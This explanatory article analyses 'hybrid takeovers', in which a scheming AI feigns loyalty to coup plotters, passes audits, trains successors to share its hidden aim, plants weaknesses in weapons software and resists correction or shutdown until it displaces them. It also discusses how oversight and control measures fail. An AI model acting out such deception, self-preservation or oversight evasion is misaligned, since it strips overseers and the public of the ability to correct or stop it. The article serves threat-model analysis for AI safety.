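# Hybrid takeovers: when a misaligned AI gains power through a human group's coup

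## What a hybrid takeover is

A hybrid takeover is a seizure of power that begins as a human plot and ends with an AI in charge. A small group uses advanced AI to take over a country, believing that the AI is loyal to them. The AI helps because the coup also serves its own aims, and later it pushes the group aside. Most lists of AI risks separate people misusing AI to seize power from AI systems seizing it for themselves, but a hybrid takeover involves both.

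No hybrid takeover has happened. The case for taking the idea seriously rests on written scenarios, comparisons with human allies and guards who turned on the rulers they served, and laboratory experiments on models far too weak to run a coup. For instance, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to urge users towards extreme harmful acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions and to behave normally otherwise. Such evidence can show that individual steps are possible and fit together, but there is no track record for estimating how likely they are, so the probabilities people quote are guesses. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up".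 His figure for AI takeover was about the same.

### Alignment, takeover and coup

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what some person or body wants it to do. Developers shape a model's aims through training, rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing the aims in directly, so the resulting aims may differ from the ones they had in mind. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment can be obvious, as when a model keeps ignoring instructions, or hidden. An AI that hides its real aims from its overseers in order to pursue them later is scheming, which some writers call being deceptively misaligned.

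An AI's principal is the person or body whose interests it serves, openly or in secret. Alignment does not determine who that is. An AI that faithfully helps a general overthrow a parliament is aligned with the general, however bad that is for everyone else. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, said to Davidson that alignment is the very technology that would give a president a loyal robot army.

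An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over a country or the world against the will of the people in it. Much of the literature uses the looser term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, covers loss of control as a hypothetical risk. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the term there means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that disruption alone could cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. A hybrid takeover is narrower, because control passes first to a human group through a coup and then to a misaligned AI.

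A coup is an illegal seizure of the state by a small group. In a military coup, officers send troops to occupy key buildings and announce that they have taken power. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on his own power until none remain, a process that Davidson traces in Venezuela. Both kinds need people's cooperation. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a military coup want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince them that everyone else has already joined. A small part of the army can succeed if the rest does nothing. But people can also refuse or change their minds, and Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that gave power back after discontent spread through the society it needed to run the country.

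In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI in place of human supporters. This removes much of the constraint that needing human support places on coups.

### Three risk factors

Forethought's April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI would make coups easier.

- Singular loyalty: the leader of an institution openly staffs it with AI that obeys him alone, and neither the law nor the institution. The gravest case is an army of autonomous weapons under one head of state.
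- Secret loyalty: someone, most plausibly the chief of an AI company, builds AI that appears to serve everybody while covertly advancing that one person's interests.
- Exclusive access: a few people alone can use AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and their opponents have nothing comparable.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the term "secret loyalty" when a model advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors and users knowing. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of that paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

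The three factors reinforce one another. A company chief whose AI staff openly obey him can order them to build a secret loyalty into the next model. A president with sole use of a highly capable AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient machines into the army. Forethought stressed in its report that all three factors required AI much more capable than the systems available at the time, and that the two kinds of loyalty also required governments and armies to have put such AI to work.

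The plotters only have to believe that the AI is loyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people are unlikely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, but might well attempt one if they have failed to align the AI and haven't noticed. They write that such coups might "temporarily succeed", until the AI systems seize power themselves.

### The four stages

In the first stage, the AI pretends to serve the plotters because doing so advances its own, different aims. The plotters gain a workforce that needs no persuading and will not go to the press, while the AI gains safety and access. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting models against tampering, counts a misaligned AI among the actors that might corrupt a training process, beside nation states, human insiders and terrorists. It lists the consequences for an AI that gets caught as retraining, modification or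 decommissioning, all of which a model that seems loyal avoids. Pretending also requires little sacrifice at this stage, because the plotters want wider deployment and fewer overseers, which is roughly what an AI seeking power would want anyway. A loyal AI and a feigning one would therefore give much the same help, so the plotters can learn very little about the AI's loyalty from how well it serves them.

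The coup then gives the plotters control of the state without leaving them owing much to human backers. The AI gains a position inside the armed forces and the administration that it would have had trouble winning openly, since an order issued in a president's name will meet less resistance than one from a machine. The coup also removes much of the oversight of the AI, because the courts, legislators, auditors and company staff who might have stopped the plotters are largely the same people who might have noticed the AI scheming. The plotters can't easily recruit others to watch the AI, because most people oppose what the plotters are doing.

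After the coup, the new rulers come to depend on the AI. Forethought points out that they can keep replacing people with it, even their closest allies. Strikes and civil disobedience then pose little threat to their power, perhaps indefinitely, but nobody except the AI can check its work. Forethought also warns that a single project with a long lead would have trouble auditing itself, partly because the AI systems doing the audit might have secret loyalties themselves.

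During this period, the AI mainly needs time and influence over its successors. Once AI does most AI research, the current model largely trains the next one. *AI Integrity* describes a misaligned AI as having the same direct internal access to training infrastructure and data as a disloyal employee. Forethought describes models passing on a secret loyalty to a chief executive in this way, from one generation to the next. Models could pass on an aim that no human planted in the same way.

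The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did annotation work with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In another study, clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with it. Governing a country is very different from labelling data, and these effects may not carry over. Still, a ruler who trusts his AI and finds it laborious to check resembles the participants who were less likely to correct errors.

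The last stage is displacement, when the plotters lose control to the AI they relied on. The AI then has lasting control and no longer has to pretend to serve them.

It is hard to say exactly when the AI displaces the ruler. An AI that used a human ruler to take one country may still find him useful for dealing with others, so it may leave him in office long after he has lost real power. If the AI is certain to end up in control and the ruler only believes he is in charge, some would already call that an AI takeover and others would still call it a human one. The more sensible date for displacement seems to be when the ruler can no longer overrule the AI or switch it off, even if he learns this years later.

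### What the plotters believe and what is true

Whether a plot turns into a hybrid takeover depends on whether the plotters believe the AI is loyal to them and whether it actually is.

| | The AI is loyal to the plotters | The AI is not loyal to the plotters |
|---|---|---|
| **The plotters believe it is loyal** | Lasting AI-enabled coup: the plotters take power and keep it | Hybrid takeover: the plotters take power, and the AI later displaces them |
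| **The plotters believe it is not loyal** | Missed coup: the plotters hold back from an AI that would have served them | Averted coup: the plotters rightly hold back, and the AI has to look for another way to power |

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson considers a president with a robot army. A president who knows that the AI is misaligned would be unwise to give it the army. One who wrongly trusts it may train it to be loyal to him, believe the training worked, and stage a coup. The coup then goes ahead even though nobody has solved alignment, and it lays the groundwork for an AI takeover. On this account, better alignment research mostly affects whether the president keeps power for good or the AI takes it. Davidson allows one exception, which is that would-be plotters would hesitate if everyone knew alignment was unsolved, so common knowledge of a solution would make coups more likely.

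That exception matters because training determines whether the AI is loyal, while tests and audits determine whether the plotters trust it enough to use it. A test that reveals disloyalty can stop a hybrid takeover before the coup, but a test that a scheming AI can pass does harm by giving the plotters confidence they lacked.

The table treats belief as yes or no, but real belief comes in degrees. An ambitious person who thought the AI had a one in ten chance of being loyal might still attempt a coup, if permanent rule seemed worth a nine in ten risk of losing everything to it. He might also make a deal with an AI he knows has other aims, with each side expecting to outwit the other. So distrust makes a coup less likely but doesn't rule it out.

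### Where the hidden aim comes from

An AI can be disloyal to the plotters in several ways. It may be loyal to someone else, in which case another human gains the power the plotters sought. Cases also differ in whether someone inserted the AI's hidden motive or it emerged from training by accident, and in whether that motive is loyalty to a principal or something else.

| | Loyalty to a principal | Some other aim |
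|---|---|---|
| **Somebody inserted it** | An employee doctors the training data so that the model favours him | An extremist seeds the training data with texts meant to give the model his ideology |
| **It emerged by accident** | A badly designed reward teaches the model to favour the company's chief | Training leaves the model with a drive to keep itself running |

Planted loyalties and accidental alien aims are probably the most common pairings, and people tend to think only of those. Accidental loyalties and planted alien aims are also possible. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which may be a mild case of accidental loyalty.

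In a typical hybrid takeover, the plotters think they have secretly made an AI loyal to them, but its underlying aim is one it acquired by accident. To make an AI reliably loyal, they must solve a version of the alignment problem for their own benefit and know that they have solved it. If they fail, both they and the public lose. An AI deliberately given an ideology could also displace the plotters, but few people are both devoted to a fringe cause and in a position to tamper with a leading model, whereas many insiders are capable of acting out of self-interest.

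Whether a hidden motive was planted or arose by accident affects how hard it is to prevent and detect. Someone who plants one has to change the training data, the code or the model itself, which leaves records, and the threat of losing their career or freedom may deter them. An accidental motive leaves no such records, and there is no one to deter. But an attacker who knows which audits are coming can keep adjusting the model until it passes them, which ordinary training isn't designed to do.

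Loyalty narrows the search further, because the people to whom someone might plausibly make a model loyal form a long but finite list that auditors can check one by one. Kwon and colleagues regard this as an advantage that defenders lack against misalignment that emerges on its own. A loyal AI must also have some way of recognising its principal, so auditors can impersonate the principal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Plotters could use both methods to find out whether their AI secretly serves a rival. The methods would do little to detect an accidental aim, which could be almost anything and involves no principal to impersonate.

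The two kinds of AI would also eventually treat the plotters differently. An AI that serves a person's interests needs him alive and able to say what he wants, and has some reason to avoid acts he would condemn, while an AI with an unrelated aim needs him only as long as he is useful. During that time the two may behave alike, and once their behavior differs, the plotters may no longer be able to respond.

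## A head of state with an AI-run army

In an executive coup, the plotter already holds office and commands the armed forces, and he can present most of his steps as a normal use of his powers. But he has few soldiers who will obey an illegal order. American troops are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so few would help a president overthrow it. On AXRP, Davidson mentions the friction Donald Trump met when he sought military help to deter protests. A president would not have this problem if his soldiers were machines that obeyed him.

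### How the coup unfolds

In Davidson's story, tensions between the United States and China rise, and the United States rushes to put AI into its forces. Armies are usually cautious about adopting AI, but Forethought expects millions of AI researchers to advance military technology so quickly that a country that waits will fall behind. Under that pressure, officials can easily dismiss as speculation the warning that a robot army might be used in a coup.

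Somebody then has to decide whom the machines obey. The president says that they obey the commander-in-chief, as the chain of command requires. He can describe this as keeping the existing rule, because drones have never checked whether an order was legal before following it. In Forethought's version, developers train the machines to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the machines carry out illegal orders. Writing a better rule is hard because people may not trust a weapon to judge which orders are lawful, especially in a crisis when the courts and the president disagree.

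Davidson thinks an army loyal to one man would go against the intention of the US Constitution, which limits the president's control of the military, but he is not confident that the text itself forbids it. Filan replies that the Supreme Court tends to favour the text over the intention.

Critics point out that the president could now stage a coup. He has supporters and a record of punishing people who oppose him, so he gets his way. He begins to ignore checks on his power, and when protesters come, he orders the machines to clear the streets. Davidson expects him to use no more force than he needs, because he benefits if people still see his rule as legitimate. He fires officials who refuse to go along, jails some of them and gives their work to AI. It gradually becomes clear that nobody can stop him, though it would be hard to name the day the coup took place.

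Davidson thinks a head of state could seize power with 10% of the machines if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Forethought cites the 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin), in which 60 troops deposed the president, and the 1981 coup in Ghana, which ten soldiers carried out. Neither country had strong institutions, so these cases are weak evidence of how many machines it would take to seize Washington.

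The president can do all of this in the open, claiming a legitimate reason for each step and defeating his opponents as he goes. A company chief who builds a secret loyalty into a model has to worry that a test devised five years later will expose it. The president's opponents may have AI as good as his, but they can't install it on robots the government controls, and their AI has no legal authority to act for a ministry. He doesn't need a brilliant strategist, because the strategy is obvious once the robots obey him.

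A head of state may not plan a coup at the start. Forethought finds it most plausible that a power-seeking leader first wants much more moderate amounts of power. A president could therefore have an obedient robot army for years before he thought of using it against the legislature, and he would have been thinking about national defence when he decided whether to trust it.

### The same coup with a misaligned AI

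Suppose training has left the AI with an aim of its own, which it hides. Suppose also, for now, that one model both controls the machines and advises the president.

The AI has good reason to pass its trials before deployment, because passing gives it access to the weapons, sensors and communications of a great power. The rivalry with China helps the AI by shortening the trials. The AI doesn't have to cause that rivalry, though it could exaggerate China's progress if it also wrote threat assessments.

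The rule that the machines obey the president also suits the AI, because it then has to satisfy only one busy man, who gets more and more of his information from the AI. If the AI had to put the law first, judges, legislators and officers could all object to its conduct. A law-first rule would let a misaligned AI cite the law as an excuse to refuse orders it disliked, but it would have to defend that excuse to people outside the president's circle, who could look into its reasons.

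The order to clear a protest is the first one that human soldiers might well refuse. An AI that put the law first might refuse too, and the president would learn that he couldn't rely on it. An AI loyal to him would obey. So would a misaligned AI, because if it refused, he would replace it while there were still engineers and generals able to do so. The president would therefore learn whether the AI would break the law for him, but not whether its loyalty was real.

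An executive coup repeats this test many times. Forethought thinks armies are more likely to buy AI that was never trained on coup attempts than AI built to carry one out, so even a president plotting a coup may not know in advance how the AI would act. A natural way for him to find out is to order small violations. Each time a model refuses, he has a reason to replace it, and over time he is left with models that are loyal to him and models that pretend to be. This removes the models most likely to have protected the country from both him and a misaligned AI.

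As officials leave, the AI takes over their work, which might include payroll, police records, buying weapons and inspecting the machines themselves. It also gains the legal authority that kept the opposition's AI out of the ministries. The jobs that would most help the AI displace the president may be dull ones, such as maintaining the data centres, holding the codes that shut down the drones and training the successor model. During the purge of officials, before his coup is complete, the president could lose the ability to overrule the AI or switch it off. He might not notice, because the AI would still be carrying out his orders.

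The coup therefore requires only that the AI obey the president for the months or years in which he removes his opponents. He needs an AI that really shares his aims only if he wants to stay in charge afterwards. As Davidson understands it, people who worry about misalignment mostly worry about this case, in which the AI seems aligned but isn't. If they are right about the danger, they can't also count on misalignment to make coups fail.

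Not every misaligned AI would go along with the coup. An AI that planned badly might misbehave early and give itself away, and one that expected better treatment from the president's opponents might expose him. The argument applies to an AI that is patient, good at hiding its aims and better off if this president wins. Nobody knows what share of misaligned AIs would fit that description.

### Nobody left to check the AI

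Finnveden, Davidson's co-author, wrote in an online discussion of the Forethought report that anyone who attempts an AI-enabled coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. He reasoned that the plotter, without enough people to watch the AI, must trust it with the means of taking over a country while most people oppose him.

In an ordinary military deployment, many people can interfere with the AI. Engineers read its logs, officers can stand a unit down, and legislators can demand an inspection. The president has to remove these people or replace them with supporters, because any of them could use these powers to stop the coup.

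The argument fits a secret plot by a few people better than an executive coup. An elected president may have millions of supporters, and some would be willing to monitor the AI for him. But few could examine an advanced military model, and fewer still would tell him that the army he depends on can't be trusted. Those who could do both would gain leverage over him because they could threaten to switch the machines off, and he automated the army to escape that kind of dependence. He could probably keep some human oversight, but his incentive to remove it would grow as the coup became more contested.

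Forethought suggests that a head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI advisers could ask them whether the military AI systems were loyal enough to support a coup. If the advisers and the military systems came from the same model, though, the advisers might share the hidden aim and vouch for the military systems. A competing company's model would give a more independent opinion, but the head of state would have to keep that company's staff from learning why he was asking.

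An online commenter on Forethought's report lists steps that plotters would probably take that increase the risk from the AI. They might deploy it widely without proper safeguards, put one company's AI into the military, or follow an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them or getting them independently vetted. An adviser could, for example, recommend a decree moving the country's data centres into a new AI-run agency. The decree would help the president against the courts, but it would also give the AI control of data centres that it could use against the president.

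Finnveden also thought that if the AI seized the country and then handed power to the plotter, this would be a sign that alignment was working. Another participant replied that a misaligned AI might do the same for as long as it still found humans useful, and Finnveden partly accepted this. The reply seems right about the period just after the coup, when a loyal AI and one feigning loyalty would both hand over power. Obedience that continued long after the AI had any use for the president would be better evidence of loyalty, but he would have trouble telling when the AI no longer needed him.

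### Would a president take the risk?

A president might give an AI control of his army because he wrongly believes it is aligned, even if he would not do so knowing that alignment was unsolved.

A president would struggle to check for himself whether the AI is loyal. He would rely on the company selling the system, on generals who may want it and on tests designed by people under pressure to finish. He would also weigh the risk of betrayal against the risk of facing a rival whose army was already automated. Once he trusted the AI to fight a war, he would need little more trust to use it at home, because it would already control the weapons. The head of an AI company knows much more about how the AI was made, so the fear of betrayal might deter him more.

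The objection is stronger if doubts about the AI are public. Generals could then refuse to accept the machines, legislators could refuse to pay for them, and the president's own allies would have reason to worry about their safety. They are unlikely to do any of this when the AI has passed every test and most experts believe it is safe, which is the situation a scheming AI would try to create.

### Hundreds of separate systems

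This section has so far assumed that one model controls the whole army, which is unrealistic. On AXRP, Davidson says he doesn't expect a general model such as a future GPT-7 to control all the drones and robots directly. He expects hundreds of specialised AI systems, running hundreds of kinds of equipment that interact in complicated ways. He sees this as an obstacle for a company that wants to take over the army through its own model. The model would have to help design all these systems so that the company could eventually control them, while contractors reviewed the designs and the military looked for foreign sabotage. Davidson doesn't know how hard this would be, but suspects it might be very hard.

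A president would have an easier time than a company, because each system is supposed to obey the chain of command that he heads. But systems from different suppliers are trained differently, so some might refuse an illegal order that others would obey. If enough of them actively opposed the coup, it could fail. This is one reason Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several providers.

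A misaligned AI would find it harder to displace the president than he found it to seize power. The other AI systems obey him and have no reason to obey the misaligned one, and if some of them have hidden aims, those aims may differ from its own. The president could also use some systems to watch others. He therefore has some protection after the coup as long as he keeps a variety of systems.

The AI could get around this in several ways. If it handles the president's communications, it could issue orders in his name, and systems that work properly would carry them out. It might also persuade the systems. Forethought suggests that a leader could use powerful AI advisers to search for legal arguments that would convince military AI to support a coup, including loopholes that human soldiers would not take seriously. An AI adviser could use the same arguments for its own purposes.

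Hundreds of systems may also be less varied than one would expect. If one AI project is far ahead of the others, most contractors may have to use its AI to design their weapons. Forethought warns that AIs designing military systems in a hurry may reuse the same software across most of them, so a few vulnerabilities would be enough to compromise the majority. The AIs could also insert such flaws on purpose. A misaligned AI that did much of the design work could therefore gain a way into systems it didn't run. Like the president, it might need to control only a fraction of the forces if the rest stayed passive.

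The protection from separate systems therefore depends more on who designed them than on how many there are. Systems from companies that use different models and check each other's work would be a serious obstacle to both the president and the AI. But the rush to deploy that starts Davidson's scenario makes this independence harder to maintain.

### Human control, by which humans?

Governments have begun making statements about human control of military AI. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*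 (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI" ("super intelligence"), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

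Bessent did not say which humans should be involved, which is the main question for an executive coup. A president who orders drones to surround the legislature, or a party leader who orders them to clear a square, has kept a human involved. Davidson thinks the risk of an executive coup is very large in China and Russia because their leaders start from such a strong position, though he says a coup in China might only cement the existing system. A rule against coups would have to require the agreement of people the leader could not simply dismiss.

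The agreement would work better against an AI that launched an attack on its own initiative, because that AI would be breaking an explicit rule. In a hybrid takeover, the AI does not need to do that while the president is still useful to it. It can propose operations for him to approve. An outside observer would see a human authorising each one, even after he had lost the ability to refuse.

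## A company chief who makes the company's AI secretly loyal

The head of an AI company commands no troops and has no authority outside the company, but he has great influence over how it trains its AI. If he can make that AI loyal to him before governments and armies adopt it, they will unknowingly put AI that serves him into their offices and weapons. According to Forethought, a secret loyalty could also serve a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power. But an executive can demand models without the usual restrictions, and as AI replaces the company's researchers, fewer people are left who might notice what he is doing.

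### From a private conversation to the White House

The most detailed version of this plot is *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published in October 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is set in the world of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario in which OpenBrain, a fictional American company, makes very fast AI progress and builds models named Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5.

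By July 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 are doing most of OpenBrain's software research. The chief executive founded the company to cure diseases and fix the climate, and he also likes being in control. He expects the government to panic soon and nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI. He wonders whether he could make the AI secretly loyal to him. He lacks the technical skill, and he would not dare ask an engineer for something so close to treason. But he can privately use a version of Agent-3 that refuses nothing and keeps no record of their conversations. It tells him that a team of its copies could do the job if he got them more access. He becomes more convinced as they discuss the plan.

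In August, officials call for more oversight, and the chief sees that he is losing his chance. He gets the access from a few compliant employees by claiming to investigate spies, and the copies retrain the company's models. When Agent-4 arrives, it seems to follow OpenBrain's rules for its models, but its real goal is to advance the chief's interests. He hasn't decided what to do with it, but he thinks it is better to act while he can and choose later.

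The president soon puts OpenBrain under a committee of officials and company representatives, and the chief loses his special access. Some members consider taking more power for themselves, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It also trains its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to the chief. In early 2028, Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to merge the country's AI computing power into one project, which sidelines the rival companies. The rival chiefs distrust OpenBrain's chief and demand that their own AIs audit Agent-5. Agent-5 recognises the tests and passes them, and the rival chiefs come across as envious.

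Agent-5 then spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. It develops the software for autonomous weapons and leaves hidden weaknesses in it. It advises nearly every ambitious person in the country, but it does better work for the chief and quietly fails his rivals at important moments. An ally of the chief wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. By now he could probably stage a military coup, but he doesn't need one. He replaces the president's advisers with his own people until the president is only a figurehead. When China wants to divide Earth and space into spheres of influence, its diplomats negotiate with him first.

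In the online discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one commenter doubted that such subtle help could achieve so much. They guessed it would raise the chief's odds of becoming dictator at most tenfold, from a very low starting point, and thought TikTok could never have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power even if it had wanted to. The author replied that Agent-5 was meant to be superhuman at politics, and that even an AI only as good as the best human politicians might succeed if it knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. The commenter then accepted that a wildly superhuman AI would probably succeed.

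An AI that can turn one executive among many into the ruler of a country could do the same for someone else, or turn the country against the chief. His plot probably fails if the AI is too weak to do this, and if it succeeds, he stays in power only as long as the AI supports him.

### What the scenario takes for granted

The AI Futures Project makes two main assumptions. The first is that developers solve alignment in time, so the leading AIs have the goals their developers intend. The second is that checking an AI's goals is harder than instilling them, so nobody catches the plot. Perhaps the tests fail because the AIs recognise or sabotage them, or good tests exist but the company doesn't run them. The group also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its chief wants power.

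The group admits that its two main assumptions are in tension, since developers who can't tell what goals an AI has will struggle to make sure it has the right ones. How much this endangers the chief depends on why the checks fail. If good tests exist but nobody runs them, he could in principle have them run. If no good test exists, he knows as little as everyone else and can rely only on a general belief that training works, which nobody has been able to confirm on models as capable as Agent-4.

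The AI Futures Project says this combination of assumptions is fairly common at leading AI companies, but that safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about the first one, which the group itself thinks may well be false. A reader asked whether aligning a superintelligence to one person might be easier than aligning it to the values of a whole society. A reply on the group's blog said that the single-person version probably already contained the hard part of the problem, and that "we don't know how to do that". If alignment fails and nobody can check whether it worked, the chief's coup becomes a hybrid takeover.

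Members of the group put the probability of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that no AI takeover happens. They would go higher if they included small groups of plotters. The condition excludes hybrid takeovers, because a chief whose AI displaces him has lost to an AI takeover. If the chance of AI takeover were one half, to take an illustrative figure, the group's range would be 1% to 10% overall. An unknown share of the AI takeovers would also involve a chief who tried to become dictator and failed, so we can infer little from the estimate about how many chiefs would attempt it.

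### Where a misaligned AI would leave a different record

The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover by a chief with an aligned AI and one in which the AI exploits the chief and later turns on him look "basically identical from the outside". This is largely accurate for most of the scenario.

When the chief asks Agent-3 whether his plan would work, a loyal AI would give him an honest estimate, but an AI with its own aims would want to encourage him, because the plan lets its copies shape the next model with nobody watching. Agent-3 could also mislead him without scheming. In *AI 2027*, it tells people what they want to hear when nobody can easily check the answer. Forethought's 2025 report contains a similar scene. Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a government AI project, fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser proposes making every future system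 secretly loyal to him. Forethought presents this as a story about human ambition, but a misaligned adviser would have reason to propose the same thing.

The retraining is the first real chance to tell the two versions apart. Data chosen to make a model serve the chief should differ from data chosen to give it some other aim, and an expert with the full record might see the difference. But the chief isn't an expert, and he has kept the experts away. Even an expert might not be able to tell from the data, because, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes, models can pick up traits from training data that looks innocuous. A misaligned Agent-4 would also have to pretend to follow the company's rules in front of the staff and pretend to serve the chief in private.

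Investigators might find evidence of the plot and still not know whom the AI serves. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 post by Dave Banerjee, argues that defenders could catch such plots by monitoring what people ask AI researchers to do, because a human plotter has to make the request in nearly plain language. A record of these requests would prove that the chief asked for a loyal AI, but not that the AI was actually loyal to him. If investigators then found and removed the loyalty he had planted, they might stop looking and leave another hidden aim in place.

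The committee's arrival changes the chief's position more than he realises. Either AI would talk the members out of grabbing power, since anyone who gained control of the AI could interfere with its plans. But the chief has lost his special access and has one vote among many. If he began to doubt the AI, he could no longer have it retrained in private, and he might have to confess to persuade the committee to act. By early 2028 Agent-5 can fool every available auditor, so the committee can't help him either. If displacement happens when a ruler can no longer overrule the AI or switch it off, a misaligned AI displaces this chief months before his ally wins the presidency and the chief gains the public power the AI got for him.

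While the chief is gaining power, a misaligned AI might hedge by helping several ambitious people, so that it could replace him if he became difficult. The chief would see only that his own career was going well, but someone who compared the advice the AI gave to hundreds of politicians might detect the hedging.

Once he rules, he could test the AI with orders that a misaligned one would hate to carry out, such as handing half its data centres to a rival model or letting outside scientists retrain it. Compliance would be good evidence of loyalty, but refusal would be harder to interpret. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a 2026 forum post, points out that serving someone's interests might mean obeying his instructions or pursuing what he values. An AI that is loyal in the second sense might refuse to weaken itself because doing so would endanger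 him, and a disloyal AI would give the same explanation.

### Training the next model

The plot depends on Agent-4 passing its loyalty to Agent-5. Otherwise, the chief would have to plant the loyalty again in every new model and risk exposure each time. The AI Futures Project remarks that passing on the loyalty amounts to Agent-4 aligning Agent-5 to itself. A misaligned Agent-4 would do that too, but with a different aim. In both versions, it chooses the training data, checks whether the hidden aim has taken hold, keeps the company's monitors from noticing and tells the chief that the work went well.

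In the ending of *AI 2027* in which the race continues, Agent-4 is the misaligned counterpart of an AI secretly loyal to the chief. Agent-4 wants roughly to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. According to a passage quoted in *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, it builds Agent-5 around the goal "make the world safe for Agent-4". An AI loyal to the chief would build Agent-5 to make the world safe for him. As long as rival companies, suspicious officials and possible audits threaten them both, the two AIs would act in much the same way.

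The chief can also lose control without anyone deceiving him. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-3 try to align Agent-4 with OpenBrain's rules but fail, partly because they can't judge well enough whether they have succeeded. A loyal Agent-4 could fail to align Agent-5 in the same way and honestly report success.

These risks compound over generations of models. If each model has a 95% chance of passing the loyalty on intact, the chance that it survives five handovers is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. After ten it is about 60%. For the loyalty to have a 95% chance of surviving five handovers, each one must succeed about 99% of the time. The calculation assumes that every handover carries the same independent risk, and more capable models might be better at passing the loyalty on. But at the scenario's pace, AI research could go through many generations in a few years.

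He would also have trouble correcting a mistake in the loyalty he planted. Banerjee argues in his 2026 post that developers keep training their models, so a planted loyalty has to survive that training. The chief must therefore make the model resist attempts to change its aims, even by faking good behaviour when it suspects such an attempt. If the planted aim is slightly wrong, the model will resist the chief's corrections as well.

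Companies are already handing this kind of work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned AI agents make their more capable successors misaligned too and sabotage the tests that would reveal it. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Staff at leading companies review less than 0.01% of what their AI agents do. People still set the overall direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. But the companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028, which is about when the fictional chief acts.

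### When the plot becomes worth attempting

In the 2025 essay *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects a plotter to wait until an AI can easily pass its loyalty to its successor. He imagines three models released a year apart: Agent-A can't reliably pass on a loyalty, Agent-B barely can and Agent-C does it easily. A plotter who makes Agent-A loyal has to start again with Agent-B, which doubles his risk of getting caught. If he waits for Agent-B, the model can pass on the loyalty itself, but it may need so much time and computing power that someone notices. Banerjee adds that a plotter might also act once an AI could stage a coup directly, or could persuade the relevant people to accept a loyal AI, but passing on loyalties requires a narrower set of abilities.

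On AXRP, Davidson says he strongly expects planted loyalties to become feasible before AIs start scheming on their own. A scheming AI has to work out its situation, pass every test without practice and judge when to act. Someone planting a loyalty can use a million capable AIs to train one model to do all this. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* judged that current models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might gain them in the near future.

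If Davidson is right, there is a period when a chief can make an AI secretly loyal without worrying much that it has plans of its own. But Banerjee's argument suggests that a sensible chief would spend much of that period waiting for a model that can evade oversight, conceal its work and shape its successor without help. A scheming AI needs the same skills, so the period may be nearly over by the time the plot is worth attempting. A chief could act earlier, but he would have to involve more people and might have to repeat the operation.

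### Would the chief fear his own AI?

Filan finds it reassuring that a chief who has planted a hidden loyalty in an AI has seen that an AI can have a hidden aim and still appear normal. An AI that faked loyalty to him would look the same as a loyal one, so he should worry that his AI is doing this. He might then decide not to give it power over a country.

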